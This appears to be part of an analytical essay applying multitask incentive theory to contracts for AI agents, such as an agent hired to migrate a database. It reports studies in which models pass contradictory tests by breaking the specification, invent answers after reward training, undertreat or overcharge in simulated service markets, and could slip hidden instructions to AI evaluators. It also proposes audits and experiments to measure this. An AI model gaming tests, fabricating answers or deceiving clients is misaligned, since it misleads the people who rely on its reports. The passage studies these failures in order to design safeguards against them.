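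In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured misdirection under more controlled conditions. They altered the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written specification, and told the models to follow the specification. Any program that passed must therefore have broken the specification. On tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time when a single expected result was wrong and 54 per cent of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained programming problems with one wrong result, it passed only 2.9 per cent of the time. More capable models generally passed more often, although newer Claude models passed less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

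The rates depended heavily on what the models were told and allowed to do:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
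| Option to stop and report an error | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and report an error | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

All the rates in the table are for tests that contradict each other. The strictest instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The loosest asked it to implement the specification "and pass all tests", and a second version left out those four words. GPT-5 and o3 broke the specification more than 85 per cent of the time under both versions. Removing the explicit demand made little difference, but the models were still under pressure to pass because they could see the tests and try again after a failure. Allowing repeated attempts raised the average violation rate on the SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 per cent, and the pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80 to 83 per cent.

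GPT-5 could have mentioned the contradiction in its work even without an option to report errors, but it usually stopped breaking the specification only when reporting the error was a recognised way to end the job. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. How often a provider keeps the promise in the database agreement to warn of problems may therefore depend on the model and on what happens after a warning.

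These rates do not estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work, where it is usually possible to pass the tests without cheating. *ImpossibleBench* also cannot show whether the tests drew effort away from anything else, because it has no comparison condition where passing carries no advantage and an independent reviewer scores the rest of the program.

### Rewards during training

Many developers now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The program rewards answers that match the correct one, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. This enforces one term, the correctness of the answer, and researchers can measure, before and after training, a quality that isn't rewarded.

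Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how training affects a model's willingness to decline questions that have no answer. They built mathematics problems with missing or ambiguous information, so that the right response is to point out that the problem cannot be solved. Standard training on checkable answers could reduce the rate at which models declined such problems by more than 80 per cent, and the models confidently invented answers instead. When unanswerable problems made up 10 per cent of the training material, the models largely regained their willingness to decline, and their accuracy on solvable problems fell very little.

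This result is the closest of these to displacement, because a quality the models already had got worse after training rewarded something else. The lack of a reward for that quality is a more likely cause than further training in itself, since the version with unanswerable problems also involved further training and largely preserved the quality.

However, the models did not run short of computation. A model can either answer a problem or decline it. Suppose a right response earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model answers correctly with probability c. If every training problem has an answer, answering earns c on average and declining earns nothing, so training favours answering however small c is.

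Now suppose that 10 per cent of the problems have no answer and that declining those earns 1. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of problem apart earns 0.9c on average by always answering and 0.1 by always declining, so it does better by always answering as long as c is above 0.11. If Shi and colleagues' models had been unable to tell them apart, so small a share of unanswerable problems would hardly have changed their behaviour. Their behaviour did change, which suggests that the models could recognise many of these problems, or learn to, and that declining them did not much reduce their ability to solve the others.

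Other unrewarded qualities may be less vulnerable than the willingness to decline a question, because a model can show them while still answering. For example, it can give a right answer with a readable explanation or an accurate statement of its own confidence. Training that rewards only right answers gives the model no reason to explain them well, but it does not penalise a good explanation the way it penalises declining.

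Newer commercial models offer some evidence against a general decline. METR found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the automated grader did not check, and Zhong and colleagues found less cheating in newer Claude models than in an older one. However, GPT-5 had substantially weaker code quality than the Anthropic models in METR's study. Companies change many things between models and may have rewarded good style or honest reporting directly, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training on tests.

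### Agents that sell services to other agents

A credence good is a service, such as a car repair or medical treatment, whose buyer cannot judge whether it was the right one. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated markets for such services, with GPT-5.1 in every role. Each market had four providers and four requesters. Each requester was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and only the providers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the provider 2 and solved only small problems, while a thorough treatment cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the requester. The providers set a price for each treatment, and each requester then chose a provider or stayed out of the market.

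In some of the markets, a provider had to charge the price of the treatment it gave. This check prevents overcharging, in which the provider gives the cheap treatment and charges for the thorough one. The provider can still undertreat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, which leaves the problem unsolved.

The check should make undertreatment less attractive. The thorough treatment costs the provider 6 and the cheap one costs 2, so a provider that can charge the higher price whatever it does saves 4 by undertreating. Under the check, it also gives up the difference between its two prices, so the check works only if the prices are far enough apart. If the provider charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the thorough one, it earns 1 from either and has no reason to undertreat. If it charges 3 and 5, it earns 1 from the cheap treatment but loses 1 on the thorough one, so it gains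 2 by undertreating.

Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter ran nearly the same experiment with people in 2011. The table compares undertreatment rates in 16-round markets. In half of these markets, requesters could recognise a provider they had dealt with before.

| Provider | Anonymous, no check | Anonymous, check | Recognisable, no check | Recognisable, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
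| People | 73% | 53% | 64% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 100% | 86.7% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 0.2% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise both parties' total payoff | 6.4% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 12.5% |

People undertreated less under the check. Among the AI providers, undertreatment rose in three of the eight comparisons, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The providers' instructions affected undertreatment far more than the check did. Without the check, most undertreatment rates were already close to 100 per cent for providers that had no stated goal or were told to maximise their own payoff. This residual defection leaves almost no room for displacement to appear.

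The rise from 86.7 to 99.4 per cent looks most like displacement. But the average price that requesters paid in those markets also fell, from 4.63 to 2.89. The providers might have undertreated more because each job earned less, just as a provider that has to pay for attestation might start selling copies of a database. An experimenter would have to hold prices fixed to separate the effect of the lower price from that of the new rule. Even a clear effect of the rule would not confirm that effort had moved from proper treatment to honest billing, because the two do not compete for computation here.

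The requesters did little to discipline the providers. They mostly chose by price and kept returning to cheap providers who had cheated them, even when they would have earned more by staying out of the market. Recognisable providers were slightly more honest, but not consistently. Because the AI requesters hardly used the threat they had, we cannot tell from these markets whether a binding contract removes a useful threat.

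Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, found a larger change in one-round markets with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He ran 40 markets in each condition and tested a liability rule, which forces the provider to solve the problem but leaves it free to overcharge. Providers told to maximise the two parties' total payoff behaved honestly when no rule applied, but overcharged 92 per cent of the time under liability.

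Overcharging moves money from the requester to the provider and leaves the total unchanged, so these instructions gave the model no reason to overcharge or to charge honestly. Erlei suggests that the model overcharged because the liability rule made requesters willing to hire it anyway. With no reason to prefer either action, the model could also have responded to small differences between the conditions, such as a new sentence in its instructions about its legal obligation. But Erlei and Meub found that the same goal nearly eliminated dishonesty in one-round markets with the later model, GPT-5.1.

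Neither these experiments nor the scripted workflows that Sun and colleagues ran isolate displacement between agents with an agreement. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an evaluation of AI agents that work for outside clients. The evaluation would record delivery, safety incidents, human effort and cost separately, and examine whether an agent neglects earlier commitments when new requirements arrive. However, it would compare the platforms on which people build such agents, not payment rules, and its data and scoring method do not exist yet.

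### The missing experiment

The database migration would make a suitable test. An experimenter could hire the same provider for many similar migrations and randomly assign each job either a flat fee or an escrow that pays only if every test passes. The provider would get the same test suite in both cases and know which payment rule applies. Half the jobs under each rule would have a token budget barely large enough for the tests and the rare records, and the other half would have plenty.

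The flat and conditional fees should have the same expected value. If the provider passes all the tests in 80 per cent of trial jobs, a conditional fee of $125 matches a flat fee of $100. The money should be real and go to the operator, since Belotti and colleagues found no detectable effect when they merely promised money to models. In one version of the experiment, operators choose the model and write its instructions after learning the payment rule. In another, the experimenter fixes both. If care falls only in the first version, the shift in effort came from the operators rather than the model.

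Before each job, the experimenter would plant rare records with known correct conversions and a few faults that no test reveals, such as two customers who share an account number. Afterwards, a scorer who does not know the payment rule would count the damaged records and the faults that the provider reported. Secret copies are harder to measure. The experimenter could add invented customers whose email addresses appear in no other database. Any message to those addresses would show that someone had used a copy, but copies that nobody used would go undetected. If the migration runs on the experimenter's own computers, a log of all outgoing data would reveal more copies.

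The provider must not be able to find or change the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in METR's evaluation is a reason to keep the list of planted records on a separate computer that the agent cannot reach. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) provides another reason. Philipp had AI agents build programs that check mathematical proofs, then attacked the system with deliberate defects. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the surrounding procedure ran under the agents' own user account and let some attacks through in six places until he repaired them.

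The four combinations of payment rule and budget would distinguish several explanations. These invented figures are damaged records per 1,000 rare ones:

| Explanation | Small budget, flat fee | Small budget, strict rule | Large budget, flat fee | Large budget, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests use up scarce computation | 40 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| The agent gives the tests a larger share of any budget | 40 | 100 | 20 | 50 |
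| The provider neglects rare records under either rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Work on the tests makes care easier | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |

In the first row, displacement is 60 with a small budget and zero with a large one. In the second, which resembles Wang and Huang's model, it falls from 60 to 30. The third row shows only residual defection, and in the fourth the displacement is negative. The count should include jobs in which the tests failed, because counting only accepted databases would compare all the flat-fee jobs with only the more successful of the others.

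Such an experiment need not be very large. A single mistake in a conversion program can damage every record of one kind, so the experimenter should treat each job, and not each record, as one observation. To detect a difference d between two payment rules, the number of jobs needed under each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d²,

where s is the standard deviation between jobs. The two numbers in the bracket correspond to a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If both s and d are 60 damaged records per 1,000, n is about 16. Testing whether a larger budget removes a displacement of that size takes twice as many jobs in each of the four combinations, or about 128 in all. A displacement half as large would take four times as many.

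To look for displacement that training had already caused, a developer could train two copies of one model on the same programming tasks. The developer would reward one copy for passed tests and the other for a mix of passed tests and reported faults, then have both do the migration for a flat fee. Shi and colleagues' comparison of training with and without unanswerable problems is a template for this experiment.

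A further version could test whether providers take less care when the requester can't threaten to refuse them a second job. In half the cases, the contract would oblige the requester to offer the second job whenever the tests passed. In the other half, the requester could first inspect the rare records and refuse. If care is worse when the contract binds the requester, even with plenty of computation, the lost threat is probably the reason. The experimenter would first need to check that the requester does turn careless providers away, since GPT-5.1 often went back to them in Erlei and Meub's markets.

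## Ways to limit the distortion

The simplest remedy for displacement is to reward the checked term less, but this loses some of the check's benefit. Much of Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper is about other remedies, which change who owns the result, what else the provider may do, and which tasks belong to the same job.

### Ownership, deposits and liability

A provider that owns the asset it works on bears the cost of neglecting it, even if nobody measures the neglect. In Proposition 2, the provider's work produces output now and also changes the value of a lasting asset, such as a machine or customer goodwill. The requester can measure the output but not the change in the asset's value. Work on output and work on the asset are perfect substitutes in cost, and both matter. An independent contractor owns the asset, while an employee works with one that the employer owns.

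The best contract pays the employee a fixed wage, as with the home contractor, because any reward for output would end all maintenance. A contractor who owns the asset needs a reward for output, because without it they would spend too much effort on the asset.

The worked example shows both effects. With γ = 0.5 and p = 2, a flat fee yields a joint surplus of 2.67. Suppose instead that the provider will run the new database itself and keep all the value that careful work adds to it. If the requester also pays the full value of the tests, the provider puts 0.67 units of effort into the tests and 2.67 into care. This ideal division yields a surplus of 4.67. If the requester pays nothing for the tests, the provider puts 3 units into care and none into the tests, and the surplus is 4.50.

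Ownership also exposes the provider to luck in the asset's value. If σ² is the variance of that value, the risk premium is ½rσ², so in this example ownership is better than the flat fee only if rσ² is below 4. More generally, the proposition implies that employment is more likely to be better when the provider is more risk-averse or when the output or the asset's value is noisier.

Holmström and Milgrom find this pattern in fast food. In otherwise similar stores, franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive.

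An AI agent that converts a database will rarely own it, so the parties have to imitate the incentives of ownership. The agent's provider could post a deposit, wait for part of its fee, or accept liability for later damage. Unlike an owner, who loses money automatically when the asset deteriorates, the provider loses money under these arrangements only if someone establishes that it did poor work. The arrangements therefore help only with terms that become verifiable later.

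*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for AI agents that hand tasks to one another, and it includes such a deposit. The provider places a stake in escrow before starting. The work counts as successful unless the requester challenges it within a fixed period and posts a matching stake. If no program can resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses the money. An error found after that period affects only the provider's reputation.

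This design is hard to apply to rare records because a mistake may go unnoticed until the customer next places an order. Suppose each damaged record costs the requester $5, but only 30 per cent of the damage is discovered in time. The provider must then lose about $17 per discovered record to bear the full cost. If careless work damages 100 records, the deposit has to be $500, perhaps for a job that pays $100. Many honest providers could not afford this. The requester might also never discover that a provider had secretly copied the records.

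Liability also has to extend to whoever did the work. If a provider hires other agents, Tomašev and colleagues would hold the provider responsible for those agents' mistakes and let it recover the loss from them. At set points in a long chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human user for new authority. Liability does not deter an operator that has no assets to lose.

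### Forbidding competing activities

A requester can also make good work more attractive by removing the alternatives. Holmström and Milgrom assume that an employer can forbid an activity more easily than limit it. An office can ban personal telephone calls, for instance, but would struggle to enforce a limit of 2 per cent of working hours. In their model, each hour of personal business takes an hour away from the employer's task.

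Suppose an hour of the hired agent's computing time is worth $10 to the requester when the agent spends it on the migration. The agent could instead spend the time improving its operator's own software, where the first hour is worth $15 to the operator and each further hour steadily less. The agent works on the software until another hour of that work is worth no more than what the agent earns from an hour on the migration.

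If the migration pays $8 an hour through measured performance, the hours spent on the software are worth between $15 and $8, or $11.50 on average. That is more than $10, so the parties should allow the software work and agree on a lower fixed fee. If performance is hard to measure and the best incentive is only $2 an hour, the average falls to $8.50, and the contract should forbid the software work.

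In general, a provider with stronger incentives should have more freedom (Proposition 3). Noisier measurement or a more risk-averse provider calls for weaker incentives and therefore more restrictions (Proposition 4). This could explain why a salesperson on commission can run private errands during the day while an official on a fixed salary works under rigid rules. The value of an activity is a poor guide to whether to forbid it, because one activity can be worth more than another for any number of hours and still be the one to exclude if the provider would spend too long on it.

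Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure. Ownership may explain this, because a company that employs its salespeople owns the customers' goodwill. Restrictions may also explain it, because the company can stop its employees from selling other firms' products.

For AI agents, the counterpart is control over tools and data. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving an agent that does sensitive work access only to specific operations, such as reading certain rows of a database, and only for the duration of the task. The agent could pass on to a subcontractor only the permissions that the subtask needs. The system would revoke all of these permissions if the agent's reputation suddenly fell or its behaviour looked suspicious.

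Limits on an agent's access can prevent secret copying, which a better division of effort would not. But they cover only the systems that the requester controls or can attest to, so an operator with the records on its own disk can still copy them. Limits can also prevent good work. For example, an agent without access to an outside address register may be unable to fill in an incomplete address.

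The argument for banning side activities is weaker for AI providers than for employees. If the provider can rent more computation at a constant price, its other projects take no resources from the migration, so a ban only destroys their value. Even when computation is scarce, a ban frees some of it but gives the provider no reason to use it on rare records instead of the tests.

### Giving the tasks to different agents

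If paying for tests draws an agent away from rare records, the requester can assign the rare records to someone else. Holmström and Milgrom model an employer that divides many small tasks between two identical workers. The workers should never share responsibility for a task, because both would then bear the risk of its noisy measurement (Proposition 5). One worker should do all the tasks that are hardest to measure, and the other should do all those that are easiest to measure (Proposition 6). The employer can then give strong incentives for the easily measured tasks without drawing effort away from the others. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks should have weaker incentives and a lighter workload.

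Assigning the two tasks to different providers can raise the surplus. Suppose the job is worth t1 × t2, where t1 is effort on tests and t2 is careful work on the rare records. Each of two providers has a cost of ½t² − t, where t is the provider's total effort. Under flat fees, each willingly supplies one unit, so the requester asks for one unit of each task and the joint surplus is 2. If a provider handled both tasks, any reward for tests would lead them to abandon careful work on the rare records. If one provider does only the tests and the other only the rare records, the requester can pay α = 1 per unit of tests. The first provider then supplies two units, the second still supplies one, and the surplus rises to 2.5.

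Dividing the job works only if the second provider, which receives a flat fee, takes care without being paid extra for it. Otherwise, the rare records are as neglected as before.

Holmström and Milgrom warn that an employer has less freedom to divide work than their model implies. Output and quality may be inseparable, because a worker can always hurry at the expense of detail. In the migration, speed and care are both part of converting each address, so the requester can't assign them to different agents. The requester could send only unusual addresses to a second agent, but someone must first recognise them, and an agent paid for speed has little reason to look for them.

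If one firm operates both AI agents, it can move computation from the careful one to the one whose results earn money, and the two tasks again compete for the same resources. The requester therefore needs separate operators, or at least a computation budget for each agent that the operator cannot shift to the other.

Finding the right provider for each task has its own cost when only the providers know their abilities. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, show that even with a single task, the requester is guaranteed only a share of the profit a fully informed requester could make. That share shrinks as the number of candidates grows, and as the number of possible combinations of cost and ability for each candidate grows. With five candidates and four combinations each, it is one twentieth. This is a worst case, but the model also assumes that everyone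 can see whether the task was completed, and care can't be observed in this way.

### Splitting work until every part is verifiable

Tomašev and colleagues instead divide work to make each part verifiable. Under their rule of "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part suits an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test. The rule is meant to leave no hard-to-measure work, whereas Holmström and Milgrom would give such work to a provider with weak incentives.

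The rule can make some kinds of care verifiable. For example, a requester could make the conversion of double billing addresses a separate task, with written rules and its own tests. But some qualities belong only to the database as a whole. Suppose one agent converts the customer list and writes a name as "Mueller", while another converts the orders and writes "Muller". Both spellings are acceptable and both agents pass their tests, but the customer's orders no longer match the account.

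The requester can add a task that checks whether the parts fit together. But the number of possible mismatches grows quickly, since 10 parts form 45 pairs and 20 parts form 190. The new task also needs an acceptance rule, which will cover only the mismatches someone thought of. Each additional rule that ties an agent's pay to a separate part may also give that agent less reason to look at the rest. An agent that sees only the orders may not notice the kind of problem it should warn about.

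Tomašev and colleagues recognise a similar problem in security. A criminal can split a harmful project into subtasks that each look harmless, and the intent becomes visible only when someone combines the results. They also accept that some tasks depend on taste and need a person to keep saying what they want, and that errors can emerge long after someone accepts the work. In *DelegateEval*, Li and colleagues take up the decomposition rule and also point out that completing a task does not show that the agent handled it well.

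Splitting a task also adds overhead, because every part needs a specification, a provider and a check. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that short, low-risk tasks should bypass the procedure when this overhead would exceed the task's value. Splitting suits work whose parts have clear boundaries, such as converting separate file formats, better than a migration where most of the difficulty lies in the links between records.

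### Rewards the provider cannot predict

Jeremy Bentham pointed out in 1830 that civil service candidates who do not know the exam questions in advance have to study the whole syllabus. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when the same argument applies to pay.

In their model, the requester measures two tasks, and only the provider knows which is cheaper. Suppose effort on one task costs 1.2 times as much as effort on the other. The provider's cost is then ½(e1 + 1.2e2)², where e1 is effort on the cheaper task and e2 is effort on the costlier one. If the requester announces the same reward for both, the provider works only on the cheaper task. With a reward of 0.45 per unit, it chooses e1 = 0.45 and e2 = 0.

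The requester could instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task earns 1 per unit, and that the other will earn nothing. A provider that dislikes risk will then work on both, in case the coin favours the task it would rather skip. If it works on both, the gap between its efforts is

e1 − e2 = ln(1.2)/r,

where r is again its risk aversion. With r = 4, the efforts are 0.23 and 0.19. With r = 1, they are 0.31 and 0.12. At r = 0.4 or below, the provider ignores the costlier task despite the coin toss.

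Random rewards impose risk, and the requester has to compensate the provider for it. Ederer and colleagues show that an announced scheme is better if the requester already knows which task is cheaper, if both tasks cost the same, if the provider is not risk-averse enough to work on both, or if the requester does not value balance enough. They also assume that the requester cannot simply give the tasks to two agents. The random scheme wins when balance matters and one of three further conditions holds:

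- The provider's preference between the tasks is weak.
- The provider is very risk-averse and the measurements contain little error.
- The measurement errors are very small or almost perfectly correlated.

Exact checks satisfy the last condition. Basing pay mainly on one of two noisy measurements exposes the provider to more noise than spreading pay over both would. A proof removes this noise, and with it one drawback of random rewards.

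Two of the model's assumptions fit AI providers poorly, though. An operator that runs thousands of jobs will win about half of the coin tosses, so it has little reason to dislike the risk of any single one. The model also covers only contracts whose final payment is a linear formula. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated announced contract could do better, but they consider such contracts hard for people to understand. A program would have less trouble understanding them. With exact measurements, for example, the requester could base payment on the lower of the two results, which would lead the provider to balance its efforts without a coin toss.

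The requester in this model measures both tasks and hides only how much each will count. So random rewards can balance the tests against written conversion rules that a program can check, but they don't help with a promise that nobody can check.

### Random audits

An audit can deter neglect even if the provider does not mind risk, because it lowers the average return from neglect. Let g be the provider's gain from neglecting a term, q the probability of an audit and F the penalty. If an audit always detects neglect, neglect pays unless

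qF ≥ g.

If the provider saves $20 by skipping its second look at the rare records and would lose its $100 fee if caught, the requester must audit at least one job in five to remove the gain from skipping. If audits detect only half of the neglect, the requester must audit at least two in five, and if audits cannot detect it at all, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

Audits also penalise some careful providers. Suppose careful work damages 40 of 1,000 rare records and careless work damages 100. An auditor who examines ten records at random and penalises any damage would catch 65 per cent of careless jobs, but would also penalise 34 per cent of careful ones. Let d be the first rate and f the second. The condition becomes

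q(d − f)F ≥ g,

so the requester must audit about 63 per cent of jobs. A careful provider would lose $21 per job on average, and the fee would have to rise to cover this.

A larger sample works better. An auditor who examines 100 records and penalises the provider only when at least seven are damaged catches about 90 per cent of careless jobs and wrongly penalises about 9 per cent of careful ones. The requester can then audit a quarter of the jobs, and a careful provider loses only about $2 per job. But each audit covers ten times as many records, and someone has to know the correct conversion for each one.

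The provider must not know which claims the auditor will check. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a scheduler that spends a limited audit budget on the checks most likely to find a fault and randomises which claims it examines. The reason given is that a predictable audit is equivalent to no audit for an agent that games it. This is true of the claims the agent knows won't be checked, but it will still take care with the others, just as the towns in the air-pollution study had cleaner air on monitored days.

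Surprise audits can work with attestation and smart contracts because only the sample must be secret. Users can interpret an attestation only if they know which program it names, and anyone can read the code and data of a contract on a public blockchain, so the audit's rule will be public. To keep the sample secret, the requester can choose the records before work begins and publish a cryptographic commitment to that choice. After delivery, the requester reveals the records, and the contract checks that they match the commitment.

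This arrangement prevents the provider from preparing for the audit and the requester from changing the sample after seeing the work. But the requester could still choose records that nobody could convert correctly. Drawing the sample at random after delivery, using a source of randomness that neither side controls, would avoid this. The sample must also change from job to job, since a provider that runs many migrations would soon learn a fixed one.

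Many audits of AI services detect only one kind of breach. In *EigenAI* (2026), randomly chosen computers repeat some of an operator's AI computations. Anyone who disputes a result can start a full challenge, in which a committee repeats the computation and compares the two outputs byte by byte. If they differ, the operator loses its deposit. Like a proof of inference, these checks detect a substituted model but not careless instructions. In the formula, d is close to zero for care with rare records, however often the committee meets.

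### Broader measures, evaluators and reputation

A requester can also base pay on a result that reflects the whole job, such as how much it spends correcting the database over the following three months. Baker's alignment measure explains why a rough measure of everything may be a better basis for pay than an exact measure of one part. Correction costs would reflect damaged addresses, mismatched orders and some unreported problems, but not a secret copy of the database. They also depend on how much customers use the database and how carefully the requester's own staff enter data, so the provider would bear risks it cannot control.

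An evaluator can consider qualities that nobody wrote into the contract. A human expert might notice that the new database is accurate but confusing. But experts are expensive and can judge only what they see. An AI model is cheaper, but its assessment depends heavily on which model the parties choose, as Sun and colleagues showed in a trial of 14 evaluators. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a provider can also manipulate an AI evaluator by hiding instructions in its work.

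Evaluators also need incentives. In *TRUST* (2026), a framework for decentralised AI services, human auditors earn a reward when their vote agrees with the consensus and may lose money when it does not. Suppose the reward is $1 and a dissenting auditor has a 50 per cent chance of losing $2. If an auditor finds a subtle fault and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the majority will miss it, the auditor can expect to lose $0.60 on average by reporting it (0.2 × $1 − 0.8 × ½ × $2 = −$0.60) and to gain $0.60 by staying silent. This payment rule encourages care over obvious faults but discourages auditors from reporting faults that only they have noticed.

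The size of the penalty matters as well. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) simulated 600 rounds of voting by auditors of varying accuracy. Its preferred penalty made the work unprofitable for auditors who were right 65 to 70 per cent of the time, while more accurate ones still made money. The paper notes that too large a penalty would lead honest auditors to avoid difficult cases, where a requester needs them most.

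The auditors may also need to be audited. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025) describes a storage network in which companies check whether others still hold the data they promised to store, and earn a fixed reward for each check they report as successful. An auditor could collect this reward without checking anything, so the network inspects some reports at random and fines auditors who cannot produce the proof behind them. This works for storage because a successful check, unlike an opinion that the work was careful, leaves a proof.

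Under a reputation system, poor work on one job can hurt a provider's chances of getting others, even if the errors emerge after the escrow has paid. This fails if providers can choose what they are judged on. Tomašev and colleagues observe that an agent can build a good record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. For example, a provider that converts only tidy databases will look better than one that takes on difficult ones. Competitors can also file false complaints, and one operator can create many identities, so a bad record may do it little harm.

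Reputation also has no effect on breaches that nobody discovers, and it has little effect if requesters ignore it, as GPT-5.1 often did in Erlei and Meub's markets.

### When to enforce the checked term less strictly

If these remedies are unavailable or too expensive, weaker enforcement may be the better choice, but only if the checked and unchecked terms compete for limited effort, the provider would otherwise take some care unpaid, and this care is worth more than the lost work on the checked term. The worked example with p = 2 meets these conditions, and the best incentive for the tests is zero. A separate reason to leave out a checkable term is that doing so can preserve the threat of withholding cooperation.

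To reduce the distortion under linear pay, the requester should lower the price per unit. Under an acceptance rule, it should usually lower the standard, because a smaller penalty changes nothing as long as the provider still complies. For example, moving the deadline from Friday to Monday may free computation for the rare records, but cutting the late penalty from $100 to $80 probably will not. If the requester can cheaply give the provider more computation, it should try that first, because this may restore care without giving up anything on the tests.

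Weaker enforcement of the verifiable term is a mistake if the terms are independent, because the provider does less work on that term and takes no more care. It is worse if the terms are complements, because the provider then takes less care too. It also has no benefit if the provider takes no care without pay, because there is then no care to protect.

Strict enforcement can also be right even when it clearly reduces the care given to other terms. Suppose a demanding set of security tests lowers the chance of a data leak from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but takes computation away from the rare records, so 60 more of them are damaged. At $5 each, the damage costs $300. If a leak would cost $100,000, the tests prevent an average loss of $900 and are worth keeping. If a leak would cost $20,000, they prevent an average loss of only $180, and the requester would do better with easier tests.

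That calculation includes only the requester's losses, although a leak also harms the customers whose data it exposes. Tomašev and colleagues expect competing agents to skip expensive safety checks to offer lower prices or faster work. They therefore propose that some tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data, require checks that the parties could not waive to save time or money.
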